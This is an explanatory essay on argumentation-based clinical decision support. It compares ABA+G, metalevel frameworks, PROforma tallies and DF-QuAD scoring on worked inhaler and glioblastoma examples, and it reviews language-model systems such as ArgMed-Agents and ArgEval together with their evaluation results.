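ROAD2H, the system that Domínguez and colleagues tried out in Serbia, uses assumption-based argumentation with preferences and goals (ABA+G), a method that Čyras and Oliveira developed. Each guideline recommendation becomes an assumption that the recommendation applies to this patient. Rules link the recommendation to an action and the action to its effects. When one recommendation favours an action and another opposes it, further rules make each count against the other, but the opposing one counts only if the patient has the condition that the action would worsen. For example, a warning that aspirin increases gastrointestinal bleeding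 counts against a recommendation to give aspirin only if the patient has such bleeding.

ABA+G next applies the patient's preferences, and it treats an attack from a less preferred recommendation differently from ASPIC+. If recommendation X attacks recommendation Y but the patient prefers Y, ABA+G reverses the attack, so Y attacks X. This ensures the solver never accepts both. The solver then computes the preferred extensions and, if there are several, uses the clinician's ranking of goals to select the best.

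Čyras and Oliveira illustrate this with a patient covered by guidelines for breast cancer and high blood pressure, who has raised blood pressure and a high temperature. Four recommendations apply: do standard exercise, do low-intensity exercise, do no exercise while the temperature is high, and avoid high-intensity exercise. The patient ranks the last of these above the others, which eliminates standard exercise. Two preferred extensions remain, one with low-intensity exercise and one with no exercise at all, and both include the advice to avoid high-intensity exercise. The clinician's most important goal is less pain. Low-intensity exercise achieves it, so that extension wins. (The paper also credits the no-exercise extension with less pain, which doesn't follow from its rules, but the winner is the same either way.)

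The guideline graded exercise with a high temperature as "must not" and low-intensity exercise as only "should". The translation into ABA+G keeps the direction of each recommendation but drops its strength, so "must not" has no more force than "should not". A guideline's firmest prohibition can therefore lose to milder advice unless the patient or clinician supplies a ranking that protects it.

The COPD example in ROAD2H also has four recommendations: give a short-acting muscarinic antagonist, give a short-acting beta-agonist, heed the warning about beta-agonists and heart rhythm, and vaccinate patients over 64 against pneumococcal infection. The beta-agonist and the warning object to each other. The muscarinic drug is an alternative to the beta-agonist and has no quarrel with the warning. The solver returns two extensions:

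| Extension | Inhaler | Warning about beta-agonists | Pneumococcal vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Muscarinic antagonist | Included | Included |
| 2 | Beta-agonist | Not included | Included |

ROAD2H turns each extension into a care plan. Both plans include the vaccine because nothing conflicts with it. The output marks the beta-agonist as the preferable drug, but the solver still returns both plans.

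Comparing the muscarinic and beta-agonist plans is more useful than comparing A and B, because both plans include an inhaler. If the clinician's goals are to keep the man's airflow stable and to avoid a higher risk of rhythm disturbances, the muscarinic plan would achieve both and the beta-agonist plan only one. ABA+G would therefore select the muscarinic plan whichever goal the clinician ranked first.

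The hospital never used this step because Heliant, the company that supplied the electronic record, left out the ordering of treatments to keep the screen simple. Domínguez and colleagues therefore evaluated the system without preferences or goals. For their test patient, the doctor ticked the beta-agonist and the program offered three plans, one built around that drug and two around alternatives.

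### CONSULT: arguing about the ranking

ROAD2H's method takes preferences as given. CONSULT, the project for stroke patients that the treatment schemes came from, lets people argue about those preferences. Kökciyan, Sassoon and colleagues do this in *Applying Metalevel Argumentation Frameworks to Support Medical Decision Making* with metalevel argumentation, which treats statements about arguments as arguments themselves.

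For each ordinary argument X, the program creates two new ones, "X is justified" and "X is rejected". Each attack becomes an argument of the form "X defeats Y", and each preference becomes "X is preferable to Y". A fixed set of rules then connects them:

- "X defeats Y" attacks "Y is justified".
- "X is rejected" attacks "X defeats Y".
- "X is justified" attacks "X is rejected".
- "X is preferable to Y" attacks "Y defeats X".
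- "X is preferable to Y" and "Y is preferable to X" attack each other.

One example is Jane, a 60-year-old stroke survivor with back pain. The program builds one argument for ibuprofen and one for naproxen. If she prefers ibuprofen, her preference attacks the claim that the argument for naproxen defeats the argument for ibuprofen.

The method is most useful when people dispute a preference, as in the inhaler case but not in Jane's. Suppose the wife says that B is preferable because safety comes first, and the doctor says that A is preferable because her husband needs to breathe. The two preferences attack each other, and the grounded extension is empty. The doctor's partner in the practice then argues that the man's breathlessness is too mild to outweigh a risk to his heart. This argument attacks the doctor's preference and has no attacker itself, so the solver accepts it, rejects the doctor's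 preference and accepts the wife's. Her preference removes the claim that A defeats B. That leaves "B is justified" with no attacker, so the solver accepts it.

People can dispute attacks in the same way. Kökciyan and colleagues point out that arguments for different options usually attack each other, but that people may disagree about whether those options exclude one another. A nurse who thinks a patient has both COPD and heart failure could challenge a program that treats the two diagnoses as mutually exclusive.

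The translation produces an ordinary network of arguments and attacks, so CONSULT can use an existing solver to compute the grounded extension. But it also makes the network larger. A and B, with their two attacks and two rival preferences, become eight arguments.

### Limits at the size of one patient

Running time is unlikely to be a problem for a single treatment decision. In the procedure for the grounded extension, every round except the last settles at least one more argument, so a few hundred arguments need only a few hundred rounds. Preferred extensions are harder to compute because each independent tie doubles their number, so ten ties produce 1,024. The number of arguments can multiply in the same way if there are several rules for each step. But both ABA+G examples above have only four recommendations. Running time could matter more in a system that monitors many patients continuously,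 since CONSULT rebuilds its whole network whenever the data change, and Kökciyan and colleagues leave faster updating to future work.

Extensions become too numerous to read long before they become too numerous to compute. A patient with several illnesses might easily have five unrelated two-way ties, which produce 32 care plans, more than a doctor is likely to read. The system could present the five choices separately instead. Domínguez and colleagues evaluated ROAD2H on a single guideline, and they expect more complex interactions when several guidelines apply to one patient.

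Doctors may be swayed by the order of even a short list. ROAD2H displayed its plans in no particular order, yet the lung specialists chose the top one in 72% of cases. However, in the case that Domínguez and colleagues describe, the top plan was also the one built around the drug the doctor had ticked, which could also explain a preference for it.

Reporting only the grounded extension avoids long lists. Rotolo and Sartor favour this cautious approach in law when no priority settles a conflict, especially where the result is an obligation or a sanction. A court can decline to impose an obligation it cannot establish, but a doctor has no equivalent option, because leaving a breathless man untreated is also a decision about his care.

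The grounded extension can also leave out advice that nobody would reject. Suppose the arguments for the two inhalers attack each other, and both attack the argument that the patient isn't starting an inhaler and needs no training in how to use one. Both preferred extensions include the training, since he will need it whichever drug he gets. The grounded extension contains neither inhaler argument, so it leaves out the training too. A clinical system should probably report what all the preferred extensions have in common, and then the choices that remain.

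Disputed rankings are the most serious limit, because a bad ranking can produce a confident but wrong recommendation. In another of Čyras and Oliveira's examples, a patient has gastrointestinal bleeding and aspirin is the only drug of its kind available. One recommendation is to give aspirin to reduce clotting, and the other is to avoid it because of the bleeding. The patient would rather take something than nothing, while the clinician puts avoiding bleeding first. Under ABA+G's definitions, the patient's preference settles the conflict before the solver applies the clinician's goals, so the system recommends aspirin despite the bleeding.

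An author could prevent this with a rule that rejects aspirin whenever bleeding is recorded as a fact. That argument would use no assumptions, so no preference could reverse it, but nobody could contest it even if the record of bleeding were wrong. Metalevel argumentation would leave the question open to argument, and would help when one side has a reason that the other accepts. If the patient and the clinician value different things, their preferences attack each other and the solver returns a tie.

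A ranking of goals also can't express every preference. In ABA+G, a plan either achieves a goal or doesn't, and a plan that achieves the most important goal beats one that achieves all the other goals. The wife may well agree that breathing comes first and still think that a slight improvement in her husband's breathing isn't worth a large risk to his heart. To represent that judgement, a system needs some measure of how much each reason counts.

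## Weighing reasons with numbers

John Fox's group in London was already attaching measures of confidence to arguments in the early 1990s. In *Argumentation as a General Framework for Uncertain Reasoning*, Fox, Krause and Elvang-Gøransson (2013; written in 1993 and put online in 2013) set out the underlying "logic of argument". Each argument has three parts: a sentence, the grounds for it, and a sign that shows how much confidence the grounds warrant. In their example, the sentence is that a patient has cancer, and the grounds are that she is elderly and has recently lost weight.

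The system's builder chooses the signs, and that choice determines how the program combines arguments. One simple set has two signs, + for ordinary support and ++ for certainty. If any argument for the sentence is marked ++, the sentence is certain. Otherwise the program counts the arguments. The signs can also be numbers between 0 and 1, which the program combines by a rule that the paper traces to Bernoulli in 1713. Two arguments with strengths of 0.7 and 0.5 have a combined strength of 0.7 + 0.5 − (0.7 × 0.5) = 0.85. Fox and colleagues chose these numbers arbitrarily and treated the patient's two symptoms as independent.

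Neither total includes reasons to think that she doesn't have cancer. The program has to total those reasons separately and then compare the two sides. It can also discard defeated arguments before counting the rest.

### Pros and cons in PROforma

PROforma, the group's language for clinical guidelines, applies this idea to the arguments for and against each option. *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines* (Sutton, Taylor and Earle, 2006) describes an argument as a logical expression that, if true, influences the recommendation. For the inhaler, "the patient has cardiovascular disease" could be an argument against the beta-agonist.

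When an expression is true of the patient, the software records it as a reason for or against the option, with an explanation. *Rapid translation of clinical guidelines into executable knowledge* (Fox, Khan and colleagues, 2020) describes how reasons accumulate as data arrive and the software keeps updating its confidence in every option. Authors usually start without numbers and can add weights if they have statistics to base them on. Missing data produce no reasons, so the man's palpitations can't count against the drug until somebody enters them.

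The simplest way to total the reasons is the Bentham rule, which subtracts the sum of the cons from the sum of the pros. Fox, Cooper and Glasspool (2013) describe this rule in *A Canonical Theory of Dynamic Decision-Making* and acknowledge that probability theory is widely regarded as the correct method. But in many settings nobody can estimate the probabilities objectively, or put costs and benefits on a single scale.

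A tally is easy to read, and the reasons behind it are easy to inspect. *PROforma guidelines and care pathways* (Fox, Patkar and colleagues, 2006) shows a screen from a system for women with suspected breast cancer. The system recommends an ultrasound scan and advises against a mammogram. The doctor can open the mammogram option, read the arguments on both sides and follow links to the literature.

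A total doesn't show how closely balanced the reasons are. An option with one reason for it and none against scores +1, and so does an option with six for and five against, although people are much more likely to disagree about the second. Every reason also counts equally unless somebody has weighted it. Fox and colleagues simulate two software agents choosing a drug for Mrs Smith, who may have had a heart attack, though they say the medicine isn't meant to be realistic. Aspirin and clopidogrel both relieve pain, prevent clots and are easy to obtain, but aspirin is also cheap, so it leads by four reasons to three. The second agent then finds that Mrs Smith has gastritis, which aspirin makes worse, and the simulation switches to clopidogrel. But an unweighted tally would be tied at three each, because the harm to her stomach would only cancel out aspirin's low price. The program must have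 given the gastritis extra weight or used reasons that the paper doesn't list.

A list of pros and cons also can't properly represent the doctor's reply that the rhythm warning concerns high doses. Xiao and Greer (2023), in *Linked Argumentation Graphs for Multidisciplinary Decision Support*, label each argument "for" or "against", give it a weight and rank the options by their totals. This works for the warning, which is an argument against the drug, but the doctor's reply is an argument against the warning. If he enters it as a reason for the drug, it will still count in the drug's favour after somebody withdraws the warning.

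### Scoring a graph of arguments

A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) keeps numerical weights but also records which argument each reason attacks or supports. It consists of a finite set of arguments, an attack relation, a support relation and a base score between 0 and 1 for each argument. One argument can't both attack and support the same target. A scoring rule computes each argument's final strength from its base score and the strengths of its attackers and supporters.

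*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, the study of brain tumour treatment, uses a scoring rule called DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate. The rule first combines the arguments on each side:

```
F(v1, ..., vn) = 0                                     if n = 0
F(v1, ..., vn) = 1 − (1 − v1) × (1 − v2) × ... × (1 − vn)   otherwise
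```

For two arguments this is the same as Bernoulli's rule, since 1 − (0.3 × 0.5) is also 0.85. Let *va* be the combined strength of the attackers, *vs* the combined strength of the supporters and *v0* the base score. The final strength is then:

```
v0                            if va = vs
v0 − v0 × (va − vs)           if va > vs
v0 + (1 − v0) × (vs − va)     if vs > va
```

The score falls towards 0 if the attackers are stronger and rises towards 1 if the supporters are stronger. It moves by a fraction of its distance to that limit equal to the difference in strength between the two sides, so it always stays between 0 and 1.

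Suppose A, the option of giving the beta-agonist, has a base score of 0.5. One supporter, that the man fits the guideline's description of a suitable patient, has a strength of 0.7. One attacker, B, that the drug could disturb his heart's rhythm, has a strength of 0.6. The supporter is stronger by 0.1, and A has 0.5 left to rise, so its final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.6) = 0.55. (These scores, and the others given for him below, are invented.)

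The doctor now attacks B with C, his point about high doses, weighted at 0.5. The wife attacks C with D, the new palpitations, weighted at 0.8. The program starts with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports and works upwards.

| Situation | Strength of C | Strength of B | Strength of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supporter and B only | – | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| The doctor adds C | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
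| The wife adds D | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

When the program accepted or rejected arguments outright, and B ranked above A, the palpitations reversed the recommendation. With numerical scores, they undo most of the doctor's gain but leave the drug slightly ahead. However strong D is, it can't lower A below 0.55, because it can at most cancel C. To lower A further, the wife would have to argue that B deserves a higher score, or enter the palpitations as a separate reason against the drug. A separate reason scored at 0.5 would lower A to 0.47, but the palpitations would then count twice, once by restoring the old warning and once on their own.

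In the brain tumour study, each treatment option has its own tree of arguments and starts with a default strength of 0.5, so a final strength above 0.5 means that the supporting arguments outweigh the attacking ones. To choose between the beta-agonist and the muscarinic drug, the program would score a tree for each and compare the results.

With scores, unlike with a ranking of goals, a large risk can outweigh a small benefit to a more important goal. If the improvement in the man's breathing supports the drug at only 0.2 and the risk to his heart opposes it at 0.8, A falls to 0.20, even if everyone agrees that breathing is the more important goal. Several weak attacks may also be strong together, so Xiao and Greer criticise an earlier method for medical teams that deleted any attack by a lower-weighted argument on a higher-weighted one.

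### Ten papers about one trial

Accumulation overcounts evidence when the arguments overlap. Suppose ten papers each support the inhaler at 0.3, and all ten report on the same small trial. DF-QuAD combines their support into 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97. With B still attacking at 0.6, A's final strength is 0.69. If the trial had been entered once, at 0.3, A's final strength would have been 0.35. Entering the same evidence ten times therefore changes the result from opposing the drug to favouring it.

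The formula would make sense if each paper had an independent 30% chance of being sound. The chance that all ten were unsound would then be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so the chance that at least one was sound would be 97%. But papers that share a trial also share its faults, so if one is unsound the others probably are too. Fox and colleagues knew of this problem in 1993 and refer to a longer version of their cancer example that allows for dependence between arguments.

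Overlap also makes a bad recommendation harder to challenge. If the wife shows that one of the ten papers is worthless, A falls only from 0.69 to 0.68. She would have to discredit eight of them to bring it below 0.5, although a single objection to the trial ought to be enough.

The obvious remedy is for the author to replace the ten arguments with one. Grouping them is not enough. If they become supporters of a new argument, "the trial shows a benefit", with a base score of 0.3, DF-QuAD raises that argument to about 0.98, so the repeated evidence still inflates the score. Somebody also has to decide what counts as the same evidence. This is easy for ten reports of one trial. Ten observational studies of beta-agonists and heart attacks are harder, because they may have different patients but share a bias, if breathlessness from undiagnosed heart failure led people to use the inhaler. Together,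 such studies provide more evidence than one study but less than ten independent ones.

Another remedy is to change the scoring rule. For example, the program could use only the strongest argument on each side and leave the rest of the calculation alone. Here are the results with B at 0.6, alongside a plain tally:

| Support for the inhaler | DF-QuAD | Strongest argument only | Plain tally |
|---|---|---|---|
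| One paper at 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Ten papers at 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.35 | +9 |

The strongest-only rule gives the right answer for ten reports of one trial, but it gives the same answer for ten independent trials, which should count for more. None of these rules can distinguish the two cases, because their only inputs are the scores.

Argumentative LLMs, a system in which a language model writes the arguments, allows at most one supporter and one attacker for each argument. This prevents arguments from accumulating on either side, but the model must choose one reason or combine several into a single argument. The brain tumour study removed the limit, which makes duplicate arguments possible again.

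Yin and colleagues put a second set of weights on the links between arguments. Suppose the scoring rule multiplies each argument's strength by the weight of its link before combining them. If each of the ten papers has a link weight of 0.1, each contributes 0.03, and together they contribute 0.26, close to the 0.3 that the trial should contribute. However, the correct weight for each paper depends on how many papers there are, so anyone who adds an eleventh has to revise the weights of the first ten.

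They also propose seven principles for ranking options well. One is that adding a reason in favour of an option should never lower its rank. That is reasonable for new evidence, but a ranking rule can satisfy it and still raise an option's rank when the same reason is counted twice. None of the seven principles concerns whether two arguments rest on the same evidence.

A more thorough approach is to represent the dependence itself. In *Logic of Probabilistic Arguments*, Das combines the arguments for and against each option in a Bayesian network, a graph of probabilities in which several findings can share a cause. The program builds the network from the arguments without further input from the decision-maker. This saves work, but it's hard to see how the network could account for ten papers describing the same patients if nobody has recorded the overlap.

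### What a base score means

In 1993, Fox and colleagues listed objections to numerical methods, including worries about how to interpret the numbers. QBAFs have the same problem. Yin and colleagues define an argument's initial weight as its plausibility before anything else is considered, but elsewhere in the same paper they say the weight may represent importance, confidence in the argument's validity, or the severity of a symptom, so that a higher fever gets a higher score.

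For the man with COPD, these readings lead to different advice. Here are three scores for B, the argument about his heart, with the supporter still at 0.7:

| What B's score measures | Score | Final strength of A |
|---|---|---|
| The probability that the drug disturbs his heart's rhythm | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| The quality of the evidence that it can do so | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| How much a disturbance would matter to him | 0.90 | 0.40 |

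All three scores could be correct at once, because a rare event can be well or poorly documented and, either way, disastrous for the person it happens to. If the author scores the supporter for the quality of its evidence and B for its importance to the patient, the program still subtracts one score from the other. But 0.7 − 0.9 is then a difference between two unrelated things, and the 0.40 calculated from it has no meaning.

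The scores would be comparable if they all had the same meaning, but DF-QuAD's way of combining them works only for some meanings. It works for independent probabilities that a supporting argument is sound, but not for quality of evidence, since ten poor studies don't add up to evidence of 0.97 quality. It also doesn't work for importance. A man may care moderately about a dry mouth and moderately about the cost of his inhaler without the two together mattering almost as much to him as his life.

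The final strength generally isn't a probability, even if every base score is. An option's starting value of 0.5 is a neutral default, not estimated from data. "He should have the inhaler" is also advice, so it is unclear what a 55% probability that it is true would mean. Yin and colleagues use final strengths only to rank options. In their invented pneumonia example, every argument starts at 0.5, and a different scoring rule gives antiviral drugs 0.40, antibiotics 0.40 and a bronchodilator 0.31. A doctor could reasonably read this as a tie for first place, but not as a 40% chance that antibiotics will work.

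An unclear score is also very hard to challenge. Suppose the wife says that 0.6 is too low for B, because a heart attack would be a catastrophe. The doctor replies that 0.6 is too high, because the evidence is largely observational. They could both be right, since she means the importance of the outcome and he means the quality of the evidence, and no study would settle the disagreement. This is little better than the feature chart, where she could say only that heart disease should have counted for more.

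If the system states what each score measures, the doctor and patient at least know what would count as a correction. The doctor can correct a probability by citing better data, and a quality score by pointing to a flaw in a study. The patient is the authority on how much an outcome matters to him, and a doctor who overrules that score needs a different kind of reason. This applies whether the first score comes from a person or from a language model, as it did in the brain tumour study.

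A system could store the probability and importance of a harm separately, and multiply them to calculate the strength of B. With the figures above, B's strength would be 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018. The system would have to calculate the strength of the benefits the same way, or the comparison would be biased against B. But this is the standard expected-utility calculation, and it requires estimates of probability and value, which Fox's group adopted simple tallies to avoid.

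## Where the arguments come from

Every calculation so far has started from a handful of arguments that somebody had already written, but a hospital would need thousands. An expert can encode a guideline as arguments by hand, a program can build them from the results of clinical trials, or a language model can generate them from the guideline's text. These methods differ in how much work they take and in the mistakes they tend to produce.

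### Encoding a guideline by hand

In ROAD2H, the system for Serbian lung specialists, each recommendation is a row in a table. For the caution about heart rhythm, Domínguez and colleagues recorded the action (give a beta-agonist), what it affects (the risk of a rhythm disturbance), the states before and after (low risk, high risk) and the direction of change (an increase). They also wrote instructions that match diagnoses in the patient's record to the guideline's terms, so that the rules about cardiovascular disease apply to a patient diagnosed with angina, for example.

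Clinicians and knowledge engineers have to fill in these rows together, which is why the encoding was so slow. Domínguez and colleagues don't say how many hours it took, but they say that PROforma and other languages for clinical rules have the same problem. The work also has to be repeated whenever GOLD updates the COPD guideline. The team encoded the 2017 edition, and GOLD had published several newer ones by the time the paper appeared in 2023.

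The format limits what the experts can write. The version that ROAD2H used could not yet handle drug doses, so a clinician encoding the guideline could not have included the doctor's reply that the rhythm warning concerns high doses.

Experts also make mistakes. In the published table of recommendations, the plain-English entry for the beta-agonist lists the muscarinic drug instead, apparently because somebody copied the row above, though the structured fields beside it are correct. Two other recommendations had mistakes in their Serbian translation, and the specialists removed those two recommendations from the care plan in 27.3% of cases. But someone who knows the subject can spot such mistakes by reading the row, and correcting it once fixes it for every patient.

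### Arguments from trial results

Guidelines summarize evidence, so one alternative is to build arguments directly from the evidence. *Aggregating evidence about the positive and negative effects of treatments* (Hunter and Williams, 2012) presents a framework for doing this with clinical trials that have several outcomes. The framework generates arguments that one treatment is superior or equivalent to another, then evaluates those arguments against each other.

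An invented table of results for the two inhalers shows how such a method can work:

| Trial | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Breathlessness | Beta-agonist better |
| 2 | Rhythm disturbances | Muscarinic antagonist better |
| 3 | Exacerbations | No difference |

Each row produces an argument. The first is that the beta-agonist is superior because it relieves breathlessness better, the second that the muscarinic drug is superior because it causes fewer rhythm disturbances, and the third that the two drugs are equivalent. These claims are incompatible, so the arguments attack each other. If the man and his doctor care most about rhythm disturbances, then breathlessness, then exacerbations, the second argument, from trial 2, defeats the other two.

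Suppose someone notices that trial 2 lost a third of its patients to follow-up. This is a reason to doubt the inference from the trial to the claim, so they can add it as an undercutting attack. If nobody counters the attack, the argument from trial 2 is defeated. Breathlessness is then the highest-ranked outcome still supported by an argument, so the beta-agonist is preferred.

The doctor and the wife can check an objection of this kind by looking up how many patients dropped out, whereas they had nothing to check when they disagreed about whether 0.6 was the right score for B. The table can also have one row per trial instead of one per paper, which prevents ten reports of one trial from counting ten times.

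Somebody still has to read the trials, fill in the table and rank the outcomes. In *Synthesizing evidence from clinical trials with dynamic interactive argument trees*, Sanchez-Graillet, Witte and colleagues (2022) point out that it is hard for systematic reviews to keep up with the number of published trials, and propose a computational method to help. Williams, a consultant oncologist, presented the argument-based approach with Hunter in a webinar hosted by Cochrane (2016), which produces such reviews.

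Errors from this source are typically omissions. A trial reports which drug did better on average among the people who took part. If it excluded people with heart disease, its result may not apply to this man, and the table won't show that unless it has a column for who was excluded. Trials are also often too small to detect rare harms. If nobody measured a harm, the table has no row for it and the program has no argument about it, so the program's answer is the same as if the harm did not exist.

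### ArgMed-Agents

Language models promise to remove most of this labour. Hong, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *ArgMed-Agents*, used one to write arguments about a case without any expert encoding. The same model plays several roles under different prompts:

1. A generator proposes a drug by filling in a treatment scheme much like the one that Sassoon and colleagues designed.
2. A verifier poses and answers the scheme's critical questions, which overlap with theirs but also ask whether there is any evidence that the drug promotes the goal.
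3. If an answer counts against the argument, the generator writes a new argument on that ground, and the program records it as an attack on the old one.
4. The second and third steps repeat until no new arguments appear or the dialogue reaches its limit, which Hong and colleagues set at eight.
5. A reasoner passes the resulting graph to a solver, which finds the treatments that survive.

Arguments for different treatments always attack each other. Arguments about facts, such as side effects, can attack arguments for treatments but not the other way round.

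In one exam question, an 18-year-old woman with migraines and an essential tremor (a persistent shaking, usually of the hands) needs a drug to prevent the headaches. The model proposed valproic acid, propranolol and verapamil. It then wrote two arguments against valproic acid. One was that the drug can damage the liver and harm a fetus, and the other was that it could worsen her tremor. The solver rejected valproic acid and returned the other two drugs as a tie. But propranolol is also a standard treatment for essential tremor, which is presumably why the question includes the tremor. The graph had no argument that this makes propranolol the better choice, so the solver couldn't rank it above verapamil.

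Hong and colleagues tested the system on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced. They drew 300 questions from each of two datasets, MedQA, which comes from medical licensing exams, and PubMedQA, which asks yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts. The figures for GPT-4 are percentages of correct answers:

| Method | MedQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 67.8 | 72.9 |
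| Step-by-step reasoning | 71.4 | 77.2 |
| ArgMed-Agents | 83.3 | 81.6 |

With 300 questions, the 12-point gain over step-by-step reasoning on MedQA is unlikely to be due to chance, although the 4-point gain on PubMedQA could be. Whether the arguments caused the gains is less clear, because ArgMed-Agents also calls the model many more times per question, and the test didn't include a comparison with the same number of calls but without the scheme or the solver.

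They also conjecture that the system has made a reasoning error exactly when the solver accepts no treatment. This would be a useful warning sign, but they found identifiable errors in only 63% of such cases. It would also miss errors that lead the solver to accept a wrong treatment. If a model generates a false side effect and then approves it when acting as the verifier, the solver still receives a consistent graph.

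### Training a model on Toulmin's layout

Instead of prompting a model to argue, Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Arguments*, trained small models to set out a diagnosis in Toulmin's six parts. They first had a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, write several candidates for each part of each case. Another model scored the candidates from 1 to 5, and the best ones became training examples. The small model learned to imitate these in three stages:

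1. Extract the evidence and list the possible diagnoses, with brief reasons against the alternatives. (This list takes the place of Toulmin's rebuttal.)
2. Add the mechanism that links the evidence to the leading diagnosis, and the medical principles behind it.
3. Add the final diagnosis and how certain it is, with an explanation if it differs from the earlier favourite.

The test used 897 published case reports. The "accuracy" that Zhan and colleagues report is not the percentage of correct diagnoses. A judge model rates each diagnosis from 1 to 5, and they convert the average to a scale from 0 to 100. They score the quality of the argument in the same way. Here are the results for a model with 7 billion parameters:

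| Training | Diagnosis | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses only | 31.7 | 63.7 |
| All six parts in a single stage | 30.1 | 70.8 |
| All six parts in three stages | 32.6 | 72.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32.8 | 73.1 |

Training the three-stage model to argue improved its arguments but hardly changed its diagnoses. Converted back to the original scale, its scores average 3.9 out of 5 for arguments and 2.3 for diagnoses. A doctor or relative would therefore often read a well-organised argument for the wrong disease, which may be more persuasive than a wrong diagnosis given without an argument.

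The scorer that chose the training examples also graded the results, so the model may partly have learned to produce what that scorer rates highly. Zhan and colleagues checked this by asking three clinicians to rate the outputs on 50 cases without knowing which model had written them. The clinicians gave the three-stage model's arguments 71.0, against 61.0 for reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that the improvement is real. The automatic scorer had rated the two methods almost equally, which suggests that it is imprecise. The clinicians also rated the three-stage model's diagnoses higher, at 53.3.

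The model writes the reasons against each alternative and then a conclusion, but no solver computes whether the conclusion follows from those reasons. If a nurse showed that one piece of evidence was false, the model would have to write the argument again, and it might or might not change its diagnosis.

### ArgEval: general arguments from guidelines

ArgMed-Agents writes new arguments for every patient. ArgEval, the system that *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* applies to glioblastoma, writes general arguments once and then selects the ones that apply to each patient. Most of the work happens before any patient arrives:

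1. **Find the options.** The researchers gave a language model four guidelines on this type of tumour, after picking out the relevant pages by hand. The model listed 179 treatments. They kept the nine that at least three of the guidelines mention and that don't combine different kinds of treatment.
2. **Write the arguments.** For each treatment, the model receives every passage that mentions it and writes arguments for and against, with a plain-English condition on each that describes when it applies. In half of the versions it also follows a scheme, developed with a clinical expert, that asks about contraindications, net benefit and better alternatives.
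3. **Score them.** The model gives each argument a base score. The treatment itself starts at 0.5 or, in some versions, at a score that the model chooses.
4. **Formalise the conditions.** The model converts each condition into a test that a program can run, such as whether the patient's age is at least 65.

When a patient arrives, the model reads the case description and extracts the values that the tests need. An ordinary program then removes every argument whose condition the patient doesn't meet, together with any replies to it, and the solver scores the remaining arguments with DF-QuAD.

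Consider an 85-year-old man with a glioblastoma in the thalamus, deep inside the brain. He scores 90 out of 100 on the Karnofsky scale, which measures how well a patient can carry on with daily life. The general framework has four arguments about surgery to remove the tumour:

| Argument | Base score | Condition (shortened) | Applies to him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| For: complete removal goes with longer survival | 0.80 | Safe removal is possible; Karnofsky 70 or more | No |
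| For: surgery is the standard first treatment | 0.80 | Safe removal is possible | No |
| Against: do a biopsy if removal isn't safely feasible | 0.88 | Tumour involves a critical brain structure, or Karnofsky 49 or less | Yes |
| Against: trials show no survival advantage over biopsy in the elderly | 0.70 | Age 65 or more | Yes |

Only the two arguments against surgery remain. Their combined strength is 1 − (0.12 × 0.30) = 0.964, so surgery's score falls from 0.5 to 0.5 − (0.5 × 0.964), or about 0.02. A doctor can see which two arguments produced that score, and which two dropped out because the system classifies the tumour as unsafe to remove.

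In one version, however, the model failed to work out that a tumour in the thalamus rules out safe removal, and surgery scored 0.51. The arguments and conditions were right, but the facts about the patient were wrong. (The researchers used this case to show how a correction could carry over to other patients.)

### The glioblastoma test

The researchers built 360 test patients from every combination of four ages, three results of a genetic test on the tumour, five Karnofsky scores, three tumour locations and two sexes. A language model then wrote a short description of each patient. With nine treatments per patient, there were 3,240 labels to match, each "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended".

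They ran eight versions of ArgEval on each of two models and compared them with the plain models, which received the same guideline passages and gave each treatment a score directly. The figures are the share of labels matched:

| Language model | Plain model | Best version of ArgEval | Worst version of ArgEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.878 | 0.849 | 0.443 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.863 | 0.882 | 0.628 |

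ArgEval achieved the best overall result, 0.882, but this was the best of sixteen versions run on the same test. Only two of the sixteen beat the plain version of the same model, and both used Qwen3-30B. A hospital would have to choose a version before it knew the scores. It could at least avoid the versions in which the model chose each treatment's starting score, since none of them exceeded 0.77. The researchers' explanation is that a treatment that is good in general gets a high starting score and keeps too much of it for patients it doesn't suit.

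ArgEval takes much less computation to run, measured in tokens, the small units of text that language models process. The best version read 2.65 million tokens and wrote 1.38 million, while plain Qwen3-30B read 17.83 million and wrote 5.44 million. The plain model has to reread the guideline passages for every patient and treatment, whereas ArgEval reads them once. An adaptation of Argumentative LLMs, which builds a new set of arguments for each patient and treatment, read at least 78 million tokens and matched at most 86.8% of the labels.

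The labels came from a set of rules that an oncologist had advised on and reviewed. This makes the labels consistent, but a program that ran those rules would match all 3,240 of them, so the test can't show that a model's arguments are better than hand-written ones. The test measures how closely the model, working from the guidelines, can reproduce one expert's summary of practice for patients who differ in four relevant ways. Real patients also differ in their other illnesses, earlier treatments and preferences.

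The scoring is generous as well. "Recommended" matches any score from 0.5 to 1, "maybe" matches 0.25 to 0.75, and "not recommended" matches 0 to 0.5. The researchers made the bands overlap to reflect uncertainty in medicine. But if the bands include their endpoints, a score of exactly 0.5 would match all three labels. Half of the versions start each treatment at 0.5, so in those versions a treatment with no applicable arguments would then always count as a match. A separate measure of how well the system ranked the treatments avoids this problem. On that measure, the best version scored 0.977 out of 1, compared with 0.953 for plain Qwen3-30B.

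The researchers chose these two small models partly because they fit the available hardware. A stronger model would probably have had the relevant knowledge about the thalamus, but it would probably also do better when prompted for a score directly, so it is hard to predict whether the gap between the two methods would widen or narrow.

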